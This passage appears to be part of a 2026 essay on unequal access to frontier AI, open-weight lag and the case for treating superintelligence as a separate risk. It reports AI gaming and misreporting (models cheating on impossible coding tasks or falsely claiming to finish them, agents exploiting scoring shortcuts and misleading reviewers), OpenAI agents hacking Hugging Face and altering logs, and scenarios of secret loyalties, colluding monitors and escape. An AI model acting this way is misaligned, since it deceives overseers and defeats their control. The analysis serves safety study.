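OpenAI produced its Navier–Stokes proof with an unreleased model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use their research-automating AI internally, so much of AI research could be automated without outsiders noticing. They say current reporting rules either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify which figures companies must report.

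This head start adds to the delay that researchers measure from a model's public release. Suppose a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release. The company's staff would have had that level of AI seven months before people who rely on open weights.

AI companies sometimes limit a model, or some of its abilities, to certain users. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. Britain's AI Security Institute counts the model's jump in hacking ability among the largest it has seen since it began testing. OpenAI sells Astra widely but reserves its full hacking abilities for a small group of vetted users. In OpenAI's tests without the ordinary product's safeguards, Astra had a 42.4% success rate on ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.

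Two customers can therefore pay for the same model and get different abilities. OpenAI says it does this because finding unknown flaws helps defenders fix them but also helps attackers. But the company then has to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank probably has a better chance of approval than a small hospital, although the hospital may be easier to attack.

### Money and computing power

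At its strongest setting, Astra costs about 60% more per task than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. Customers can also choose how much computation Astra spends on a task, which makes a large difference to the results:

| Astra setting | Score on the Artificial Analysis index | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
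| Low | 43 | $1.42 | 3.6 minutes |
| Maximum | 57 | $6.24 | 22.2 minutes |

On the current version of Artificial Analysis' index, the two settings are 14 points apart, more than twice the 6 points by which Astra beat its predecessor on an earlier version. Someone who can afford only the low setting is, in effect, using a much weaker model.

Most businesses can afford $6.24 for an important task, but attempts at the hardest problems can cost far more. At Astra's output price of $50 per million tokens, the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Few university mathematics departments could pay that for a single attempt at a problem.

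Inequality among countries is clearest in who builds the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Of the thirteen models that set new records on it between September 2024 and June 2026, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Countries without a leading developer can be far behind. Mistral Medium 3.5, which the French company Mistral released in April 2026, scored about the same as OpenAI's o1, which was 16 months older.

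Computing power is also concentrated. Google controls more of it than any other company, largely because it designs its own AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Open-weight models only partly make up for this, since anyone who downloads one still needs chips to run it and people who know how to use it. Smaller models help, because those that can run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of the best AI within about a year, according to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

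### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the record holder wasn't significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

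This test is lenient, and the average lag grows to six months if an open-weight model must have a higher central score than the closed model it is catching up with.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag using the Artificial Analysis index. AISI and Epoch have also measured it in hacking, using two models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Comparison | Open-weight lag | Source |
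|---|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| General capability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The real lag is probably somewhat longer than the four-month figure. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. The estimate also leaves out the most capable closed models when companies don't release them. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

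The lag shows no clear trend. Epoch's estimate of the general lag has grown slightly from its average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, while AISI's estimate for hacking has fallen from its earlier range of 6 to 10 months. Some older gaps were much longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4.

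Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, fits the recent pattern well. It scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, a score that a closed model had first exceeded a little over four months earlier. By July, the best closed model was about 5 points ahead.

### What faster progress does to a fixed delay

A delay of four months means more when AI improves faster. If the delay stays the same, the gap in ability is simply:

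**Gap in points = points gained per year × delay in years**

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 points a year before that.

| Pace of progress | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year (recent pace) | 5 points | 7.5 points |
| 45 points a year (three times as fast) | 15 points | 22.5 points |
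| 150 points a year (ten times as fast) | 50 points | 75 points |

GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 41 points in three and a half years. At ten times the recent pace, an AI four months behind the leading system would trail it by more than GPT-4 trailed Astra. People with access only to the older AI would be trying to check, compete with or defend against the leading system using a much less capable one.

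The calculation depends on several assumptions, including the scale it uses. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, explains that the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Even so, 50 points might not have the same practical importance at the top of the scale as further down. They might matter less if AI had already solved most of the problems people cared about, or more if they made AI too capable for people to oversee.

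The tenfold pace is also hypothetical. Chan and colleagues project it only for fully automated research. They measure the efficiency of software, and nobody knows whether index scores would rise in proportion. The leader would also have to keep up the faster pace for the full four months.

The most doubtful assumption is that the delay would stay the same. To keep the gap at 5 points, followers would have to cut their delay from four months to 12 days. AI would speed up their research too, so they might achieve part of that reduction. When the pace of progress nearly doubled after April 2024, Epoch's measured lag grew only from three months to four. But much of that progress came from training models to reason at length, an idea rivals could copy fairly quickly. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. A company that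 used AI to make its next discovery and didn't release the result would give its rivals much less to copy.

The simple formula may understate the gap. It gives 5 points, but Epoch found that the best closed model led by an average of 8 points in early 2026. The difference comes mostly from the generous test behind the four-month figure, since a six-month delay gives 7.5 points. If progress became ten times faster and the 8-point gap grew in proportion, it would reach 80 points.

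### How a lead could become lasting power

In his 2014 book, Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough for one project to achieve complete world domination. He thought the outcome depended on the size of the leader's head start relative to the length of takeoff. If takeoff lasted days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before another began. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. A takeoff of months or years could produce either result.

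Most recent forecasts fall in that uncertain middle. With a one-year takeoff, a rival four months behind would start its own takeoff when the leader was a third of the way through. The leader would finish first and have superintelligence to itself for about four months. Whether this is enough for a decisive advantage depends on what a superintelligence can do in that time. It couldn't build and staff a large navy, but it might break into a rival's military networks.

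Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of a domain where a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. They add that rivals who expected this might threaten or attack the leader first. A lead could therefore cause a war even if the leader had no plan to use it.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't take over the world, which is some reason to doubt that whoever had sole access to the most capable AI would do so. But its early stockpile was small, and using it would have required many people to take part in an appalling attack. An AI that could disable weapons without killing anyone might be much more tempting to use.

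AI could also help someone take power within a country. A would-be dictator normally needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and technicians to keep things working. Any of them may refuse, or warn others. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a head of state or military leader could remove this obstacle by replacing people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The coup would then need few human supporters, perhaps none.

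They also worry about secret loyalties. Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve that person while appearing to serve its users. The model might pass a security test and then run military robots for years before acting on its loyalty. If it helped train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

A small group could instead keep a powerful system for its own use. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think senior people in a company or government might use exclusive access to superhuman hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to gain power until they could seize control. Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret access could target key decision-makers with persuasion. This is plausible because AI has already beaten elite debaters in text conversations, although most of the effects in those experiments faded within months.

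Chan and colleagues base their broader warning on the premise that courts, legislatures, rival companies and other states can check someone's power only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform the rest. A regulator can't object to a system it has never heard of, and a court that takes a year to hold a hearing may act too late to stop a plan that takes a week.

Not all of these arguments require superintelligence. Human-level AI soldiers and officials could free a ruler from needing human cooperation, if there were enough of them and they were reliable. Secret loyalties could also be dangerous at that level. The danger from exclusive access depends much more on the size of the capability gap, because a group whose AI is only slightly better than everyone else's can do little that others can't detect or counter. Superintelligence therefore makes exclusive access more dangerous, but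 much of the danger from replacing people could come before superintelligence.

### Why a lead might not last

Competition has so far prevented any developer from getting far ahead. On Epoch's index in mid-August 2026, Anthropic's best model led OpenAI's by less than a point, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace, and this lead was well within the margin of error. Eight companies had models within about 7 points of the top, or roughly half a year of progress. Three of them, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, were Chinese, so neither a single company nor the US government could alone decide who has capable AI.

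Rivals also compete on price. Artificial Analysis found that Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on its index while costing about 40% as much per task. Open-weight developers add to the pressure. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. They contrast this with DeepSeek-R1, which caused excitement in January 2025 but which they say nobody used for economically valuable work at the time.

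Genewein and colleagues make the case for wide access from long-term trends. They estimate that improvements in hardware and algorithms together reduce the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then become affordable to almost anyone in the developed world:

| Time from now | Cost of the same job |
|---|---|
| Today | $1 billion |
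| 6 years | About $250,000 |
| 8 years | About $15,000 |
| 10 years | Just under $1,000 |

Prices have recently fallen faster than this. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, or 13-fold in another study. They expect AI work at today's level to become a commodity, with many interchangeable suppliers. If prices fell fourfold a year, a Navier–Stokes effort that costs $6.5 million now would cost about $6 in ten years.

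By the same arithmetic, someone with a hundredth of a company's budget would have to wait about 3.3 years to run the same job if costs fall fourfold a year, or about 1.8 years if they fall 13-fold. Either delay is short by historical standards, but long if a rival is already using the technology against you.

Genewein and colleagues give several reasons costs might fall more slowly. More advanced AI might need much more computing power, and companies might use new chips for research instead of serving customers. In cyber-defense and other contests, cheaper AI may lead both sides to use far more of it. They also make an exception for tasks that require the best model, such as working against an adversary.

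This exception matters because power depends on how one's abilities compare with other people's. Cheap access to today's AI would help a clinic diagnose patients even if others had better systems, but it wouldn't protect a country from a rival whose AI was years more advanced.

The evidence on competition and prices is good reason to expect wide access while progress continues at roughly its recent pace. It is weaker evidence about access during an intelligence explosion, especially one inside a single company. The eight-company comparison includes only models that Epoch could score, and imitators can't learn from a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of AI could preserve checks on power, and that better defenses could make the world more stable. They also think AI may become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it becomes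 superhuman in general, which would give other institutions more time to respond.

### Wide or narrow access

Giving everyone the best AI would help prevent concentrations of power, but it would also give criminals and terrorists the same AI, so the right policy is not obvious. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. The attacks needed only one click from a victim.

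Safeguards do little to prevent this once a model's weights are public. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that people can easily bypass an open model's safeguards because nobody controls access to it. AISI warns that defenders have less time to prepare if open models catch up faster. By its figures, defenders have about four to seven months while a new hacking ability is confined to closed models.

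Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos, who heads the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

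Both have a point about hacking, where attackers and defenders can work at the speed of AI if they have access to it. Papadatos is more clearly right about organizations that are slow to install updates. In biology, wide access looks riskier still. Chan and colleagues explain that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. A single rule for all AI abilities would therefore be too loose in biology or too strict elsewhere.

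One compromise is to give new abilities to defenders first and everyone else later, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for hacking. This works only if defenders use the time well and other developers don't release a similar model sooner. Nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model, yet The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risk covers some closed models but apparently not open-weight ones.

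Delayed release also does nothing about the people who have access from the start. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want AI developers to share their best systems with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access. They also recommend strict rules on how developers and governments may use such systems, and audits of the systems for secret loyalties. They want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, so that hidden loyalties in one company's systems couldn't give anyone control over all of that work.

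Chan and colleagues propose similar protections. Governments could require AI systems to follow the law, buy AI tools that help legislatures and courts check the executive, and give citizens' groups timely access to AI to help them detect and challenge abuses. Independent evaluators could make secret access harder by testing systems before a company uses them internally, or by working inside the company, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Governments could also fund better defenses, such as medical countermeasures against engineered diseases.

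Sharing access with courts, auditors, legislatures and rival institutions seems the best way to reduce the conflict, because they could check each other without anyone publishing a model's weights. But someone still has to choose who gets access, and a government that wanted to abuse its power could choose its allies. Wider access also creates more chances for someone to steal or misuse the model.

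Another option is to limit how fast the leader's AI can improve. Chan and colleagues suggest considering measures including a cap on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. If such a cap held progress to twice the recent pace instead of ten times, a four-month delay would leave a gap of 10 points instead of 50. The cap would have to apply to every leading developer, including those in other countries, or it would only change who was in the lead. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could misuse this power by slowing every company except its favorite.

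A developer can later widen access to a closed model but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. This favors caution about open release, as long as those who control the closed model remain willing to share it or can be forced to.

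## The case for treating superintelligence as a separate risk

Rules about who may use the most capable AI only work if somebody can control it. The main argument for treating superintelligence as a separate risk is that people may be unable to control it, even if they can manage everything weaker. The argument has five premises:

1. Developers can't yet ensure what goals an advanced AI has.
2. For now, safety therefore depends on people judging the AI's work and being able to stop it.
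3. People can't reliably do either with a system far more capable than they are.
4. Methods that work on weaker systems may not work on stronger ones.
5. Nobody could correct a failure at that level.

If all five are true, people need much stronger assurance of safety for superintelligence than for weaker AI, and they need that assurance before anyone builds it. Human-level AI might also have bad goals, but people could still catch many of its mistakes, shut it down and retrain it.

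Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares, its president, make the most forceful version of the argument in their 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. MIRI makes a similar case in *The Problem*, and its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. CBS News reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Both figures are personal judgements, but even the lower one would justify demanding a lot of evidence before anyone builds superhuman AI.

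Chan and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, are more cautious. They say people could lose control of superhuman AI, which at worst could lead to extinction, but they call these outcomes uncertain and note that AI could also speed up safety research. Lawfare considers the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

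### Choosing an AI's goals

Developers can see how a trained AI behaves, but they have to infer its goal. An AI that has learned to write reports its reviewers approve of may be trying to be accurate or trying to get approval. As long as the reviewers catch every error, both goals lead to the same reports.

Developers train AI on tasks that are easy to grade, in situations where it can't cause a disaster. The worry is that they can't predict what it will do once it is much more powerful and has far more options than it had in training, so differences in its behavior may only show up then. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates this worry fairly but calls the book's overall case much weaker than its authors claim.

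One objection is that an AI may not have lasting goals. MIRI replies that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, and that companies are training AI to do this because it is useful. This is a good reason to expect a very capable AI to pursue goals while it works on a task, but a weaker reason to expect it to have some further goal of its own, or one that conflicts with what people want.

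A more practical objection is that current models mostly do what people ask, but developers still haven't managed to train out behavior they clearly don't want. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, cites the companies' own tests. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These rates are presumably much higher than in ordinary use, because impossible tasks are an extreme case, but they show that training has not made either model reliably honest in its work.

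Developers could avoid the problem if they could read an AI's goals directly from its parameters. Google DeepMind's paper on its approach to preventing severe harm from AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes research on this as still too immature to certify that a model is safe.

### What keeps present systems safe

Google DeepMind's plan has two defenses against a misaligned AI. The first is to give the AI good feedback during training so that it learns the intended goals. The second, in case the first fails, is to monitor the AI's actions and limit its access to tools and data, as a company might with an employee who could be a spy. Both rely on someone noticing when the AI does something wrong.

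The argument's second premise leaves out another protection. An AI may be too weak to cause severe harm even if it tries. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues thought this weakness was enough to justify using the models of the time, but warned that this might soon change. This protection would not apply to a superintelligence.

Human oversight also gets harder as people do less of the work. Chan and colleagues worry that people who no longer take part in AI research will lose the skills to find problems in it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to alter the records of their actions, so oversight can already fail with systems well short of superintelligence.

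### Whether checking is easier than doing

People can often check work they couldn't do themselves. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, and a computer can verify a proof in Lean even if no mathematician could have found it. If people could check everything a superintelligence did, they could supervise it even if they were much less capable.

But many important judgements aren't like proofs. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light traveled through an invisible "aether", although they had no good evidence for it.

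Deciding whether an AI is safe is hard because developers can't put a powerful AI in charge of something dangerous to see whether it causes a catastrophe. They have to test something else, such as its honesty in a simulated conversation, and then judge how well the result predicts its behavior in the real situation.

Shah and colleagues want to use AI to help with judgements that are too hard for people. For example, in a method called debate, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers while a person judges the dispute. The person might never find a subtle mistake alone but might recognize it once one of the copies explained it. The ambitious aim is for the person to judge as well as someone who understood all the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to think about them.

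Debate breaks a hard question into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it may fail for safety decisions because some of the smaller questions may still be fuzzy, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. They accept that debate would be useful if each smaller question were easier than the original, but say nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

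Their other reason is that the answers may rest on a shared assumption. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there are even odds that a new model is "scheming", meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Ten papers then each provide evidence that would by itself halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000. But if all ten depend on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the chance is still 1 in 3. The developer could therefore be badly overconfident even if no individual paper contains an error.

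This criticism is theoretical, and a better form of debate might deal with it. But it shows why people's ability to check a proof is little comfort. A safety decision depends on combining many uncertain results, and the AI that helps combine them may be the one whose safety is in question.

### Experiments with weak supervisors

Researchers can't yet test how well people could supervise a superintelligence, so they study weak AI models supervising stronger ones. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced this approach, called weak-to-strong generalization, in 2023. Researchers train a strong model on a weak model's labels, some of which are wrong. They hope the strong model will draw on what it has already learned to outperform the weak model rather than copy its errors.

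The usual measure is the "performance gap recovered":

**PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best score − weak teacher's score)**

The best score is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the best score is 80%. If the strong model scores 65% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25.

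In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine AI agents powered by Claude Opus 4.6. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

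The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, although another promising method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly and don't think the result reflects a fundamental limit.

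The result of 0.97 is impressive, but the agents had help that nobody would have with a superintelligence. Although they never saw the correct labels, they could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against those labels. If people already had correct answers to their questions for a superintelligence, they could score its answers the same way and would hardly need a weak supervisor.

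The agents also looked for ways to get a good score without solving the problem. In the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right, so they could do well without using the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such shortcuts in advance, and could recognize this one once they looked. But a much more capable agent might find shortcuts that no person would recognize.

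### Where Google DeepMind's plan stops

Shah and colleagues limit their plan to what they call Exceptional AGI, which is the Virtuoso level in Morris and colleagues' scheme, one level below superintelligence. They leave superintelligence to later research because it would probably have dangerous abilities that nobody has thought of yet.

The plan does cover some superhuman abilities. Shah and colleagues expect that people with AI assistance can oversee a system whose abilities or concepts are moderately beyond their own, even if the same methods wouldn't work on a superintelligence. They say supervision gets harder as the gap widens, especially when the AI works very fast and runs as many copies.

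This is useful support because it comes from a company that is trying to build AGI and has good reason to say its methods will last. But it doesn't support a sharp line between human-level AI and superintelligence. Shah and colleagues think AI will improve without large sudden jumps, so they plan for the next few steps and expect to extend the plan as they learn more. On this view, a company doesn't have to know in advance where superintelligence begins, but it does have to stop if its AI becomes more capable than its plan covers.

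That may happen sooner than the company expects. Shah and colleagues also postponed work on "goal drift", in which an AI's goals change as it forms new concepts while working. They thought the risk was some way off, partly because AI was still poor at learning unfamiliar things, and cited the original ARC-AGI as an example of a test designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 greatly weaken this reason for waiting.

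### Whether aligned AI could align its successors

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development at the point where an AI becomes strong enough both to kill everyone and to resist when people change its goals. Developers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods need to work after it "on the first try," according to a passage quoted in Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

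Some researchers at AI companies share this concern, even if they are more optimistic overall. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Anthropic's Jan Leike says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it could then do many more things, including hide what it is doing.

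The most hopeful reply is that people won't have to align a superintelligence by themselves. If they can align a human-level AI, it can help them align a slightly more capable one, which can help with the next. Each new model is also weaker than its overseer for most of its training, so the overseer may be able to shape its goals early. Shah and colleagues call this bootstrapping and expect it to be a key part of making superintelligence safe. It requires an AI that really is aligned, because a misaligned one might do no obvious harm under close monitoring but still make little effort to align its successor, or sabotage the work.

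Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They studied ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery of users, and compliance with harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. For each kind, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed training methods, and used each one to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

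The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top method for each problem also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. It still shows that AI can produce useful alignment methods cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

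The experiment most relevant to bootstrapping used a weaker AI to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could do this only by creating training examples. Its best set, of about 2,400 examples, produced a model that scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through the full alignment training, scored 72%.

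Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch's capabilities index and Opus 4.8 scores 158. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year, that gap is about seven weeks of progress. The pair is a realistic example of one small step in capability, but it provides no evidence about overseeing an AI that is years ahead. Sonnet was also trying to raise the score on the same kind of audit that measured its success. Chen and colleagues point out that they looked at only ten problems and didn't check whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

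Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) in their main experiments. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the methods reported in the paper came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

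### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues think bootstrapping could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They worry that AIs doing safety research will produce convincing work with mistakes that neither the AIs nor people notice. Training that rewards an AI for work people approve of removes only the mistakes people can see.

AI may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. As the volume of AI research grows, reviewers will have less time for each paper, and some arguments may become too unfamiliar for any person to follow.

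Chen and colleagues largely accept this limit. They chose problems that already had benchmarks, so they could use scores to judge whether a method worked. Nobody has a comparable score for the most important question, whether a superintelligence would turn against people. Their results are good evidence that AI can help fix problems people already know how to measure, but they mostly don't address Bowkis and colleagues' objection.

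Bootstrapping also has to work many times in a row. If each of 20 generations had a 2% chance of an unnoticed serious error, the chance of at least one would be about 33%. The real risk could be lower, since a later generation might find an earlier one's mistake. It could also be higher if a misaligned generation passed on its goals.

### Whether many small steps would each be safe

Small steps make each generation of AI easier to understand because it resembles the one before. Shah and colleagues rely on this. They concede that a single jump from chatbots to AI that could replace all human labor would very likely bring a major unforeseen problem.

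The opposing view is that small changes in ability can still add up to a completely new situation. In *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, an online discussion of the book, one participant places the gap between failures people can learn from and the point where "failure kills the observer". Alignment still has to hold after that point, even if AI reaches it gradually.

An AI that had no chance of escaping human control may have behaved well for that reason, so its record is weak evidence of how it would behave if it could escape. Its successor might be only slightly more capable but be the first with a real chance. Developers can stage fake opportunities to escape and see what an AI does, but a capable model may recognize the test. Chen and colleagues took this possibility seriously enough to reject methods that made their larger models more aware of being tested.

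Advancing AI in small steps helps a great deal with problems that show up gradually, such as carelessness or a growing tendency to cheat. It helps much less with an AI that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Nobody knows whether advanced AI will be like that, and good behavior in ordinary tests can't settle the question.

### Whether people could correct a failure

People have usually made technologies safer by learning from accidents. Shah and colleagues recommend this approach for most AI risks but reject it for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation before testing a bomb.

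A misaligned superintelligence could be hard to stop because it is software. Chan and colleagues describe how AI systems might leave their developer's computers and form lasting networks elsewhere. Turning off the original would leave its copies running, and each copy could make more.

But a superintelligence would need time for physical work, and at first it might need people to do it. Governments could cut off power and network connections, and might have other capable AI systems to help them. According to Lawfare, one question Yudkowsky and Soares leave open is whether a misaligned AI would win such a contest.

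The best reply is that the AI could avoid a contest until it was likely to win. It could stay helpful while people gave it control of more factories, laboratories and computer networks. This is possible, but nobody has observed anything like it, so the claim that people couldn't recover is the least certain of the five premises. The argument doesn't need that claim to be certain, because a substantial chance of permanently losing control is enough to rule out learning by trial and error.

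What would count as enough assurance is harder to say. Shah and colleagues list four kinds of argument that a developer could make for an AI's safety, and all four run into trouble with superintelligence:

| Argument | What the developer has to show | The difficulty with superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried | It almost certainly could |
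| Supervision | Overseers would notice harmful actions and stop them in time | People may not understand the actions, and AI monitors might cooperate with the AI they are watching |
| Incentives | Training gave the AI the intended goals | Training can't cover every situation the AI will later face |
| Understanding | The developer understands the AI well enough to know it is safe | Nobody is close to this even for current models |

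A developer that accepted the argument therefore could not justify building superintelligence today, which is why some people who find it convincing call for a ban. The assurance has to come before training is complete, rather than before public release, because a system that could escape its developer's control might do so during testing.

### What depends on a fast takeoff

Most of the argument doesn't require AI to go from human level to superintelligence in months, though critics sometimes treat the whole argument as a prediction that it will.

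| Premise | Does it need a fast takeoff? | What a slow takeoff would change |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't ensure an AI's goals | No | They would have more time to learn how |
| Safety depends on human judgement and control | No | They would have more time to develop other safeguards |
| Neither works on a far more capable system | No | Earlier AI systems could help, if people could trust them |
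| Success with weaker systems may not carry over | Partly | Developers could study more generations, for longer |
| Nobody could correct a failure | Partly | More governments and companies would probably have comparable AI |

People's ability to check an AI depends on how much more capable it is than they are, and a gap that opens over 30 years ends up just as wide as one that opens quickly. But during those years, people might come to understand several generations of AI well enough to rely on them to oversee more capable systems. The third premise is therefore still true in a slow takeoff, but the problem it describes is easier to solve.

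Sudden jumps in ability matter more than speed to the worry that success with human-level AI won't carry over to superintelligence. The plan by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind is meant to work even if progress becomes very fast, as long as AI doesn't skip levels of ability. They hope AI will speed up safety research enough for it to keep pace, but they say it's hard to predict whether AI will do more for safety research or for research that makes AI more capable.

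Safety research may well fall behind, because a developer can measure an AI's coding ability in hours, while some dangerous behavior may appear only after an agent has worked by itself for days. Sonnet 5 could try more than 50 sets of training examples in 60 hours because each test was short. If each test had taken a week, running 50 of them one after another would have taken almost a year. More computers would let the developer run several tests at once but wouldn't shorten any of them.

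The claim that people couldn't correct a failure depends the most on takeoff speed. After a fast takeoff, a misaligned system might face only people and much weaker AI, while after a slow one it would be more likely to face several systems of similar ability. This helps only if those other systems are aligned. Companies tend to use similar training methods, so the others could share the flaw that made the first system misaligned.

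## The case against a line at human level

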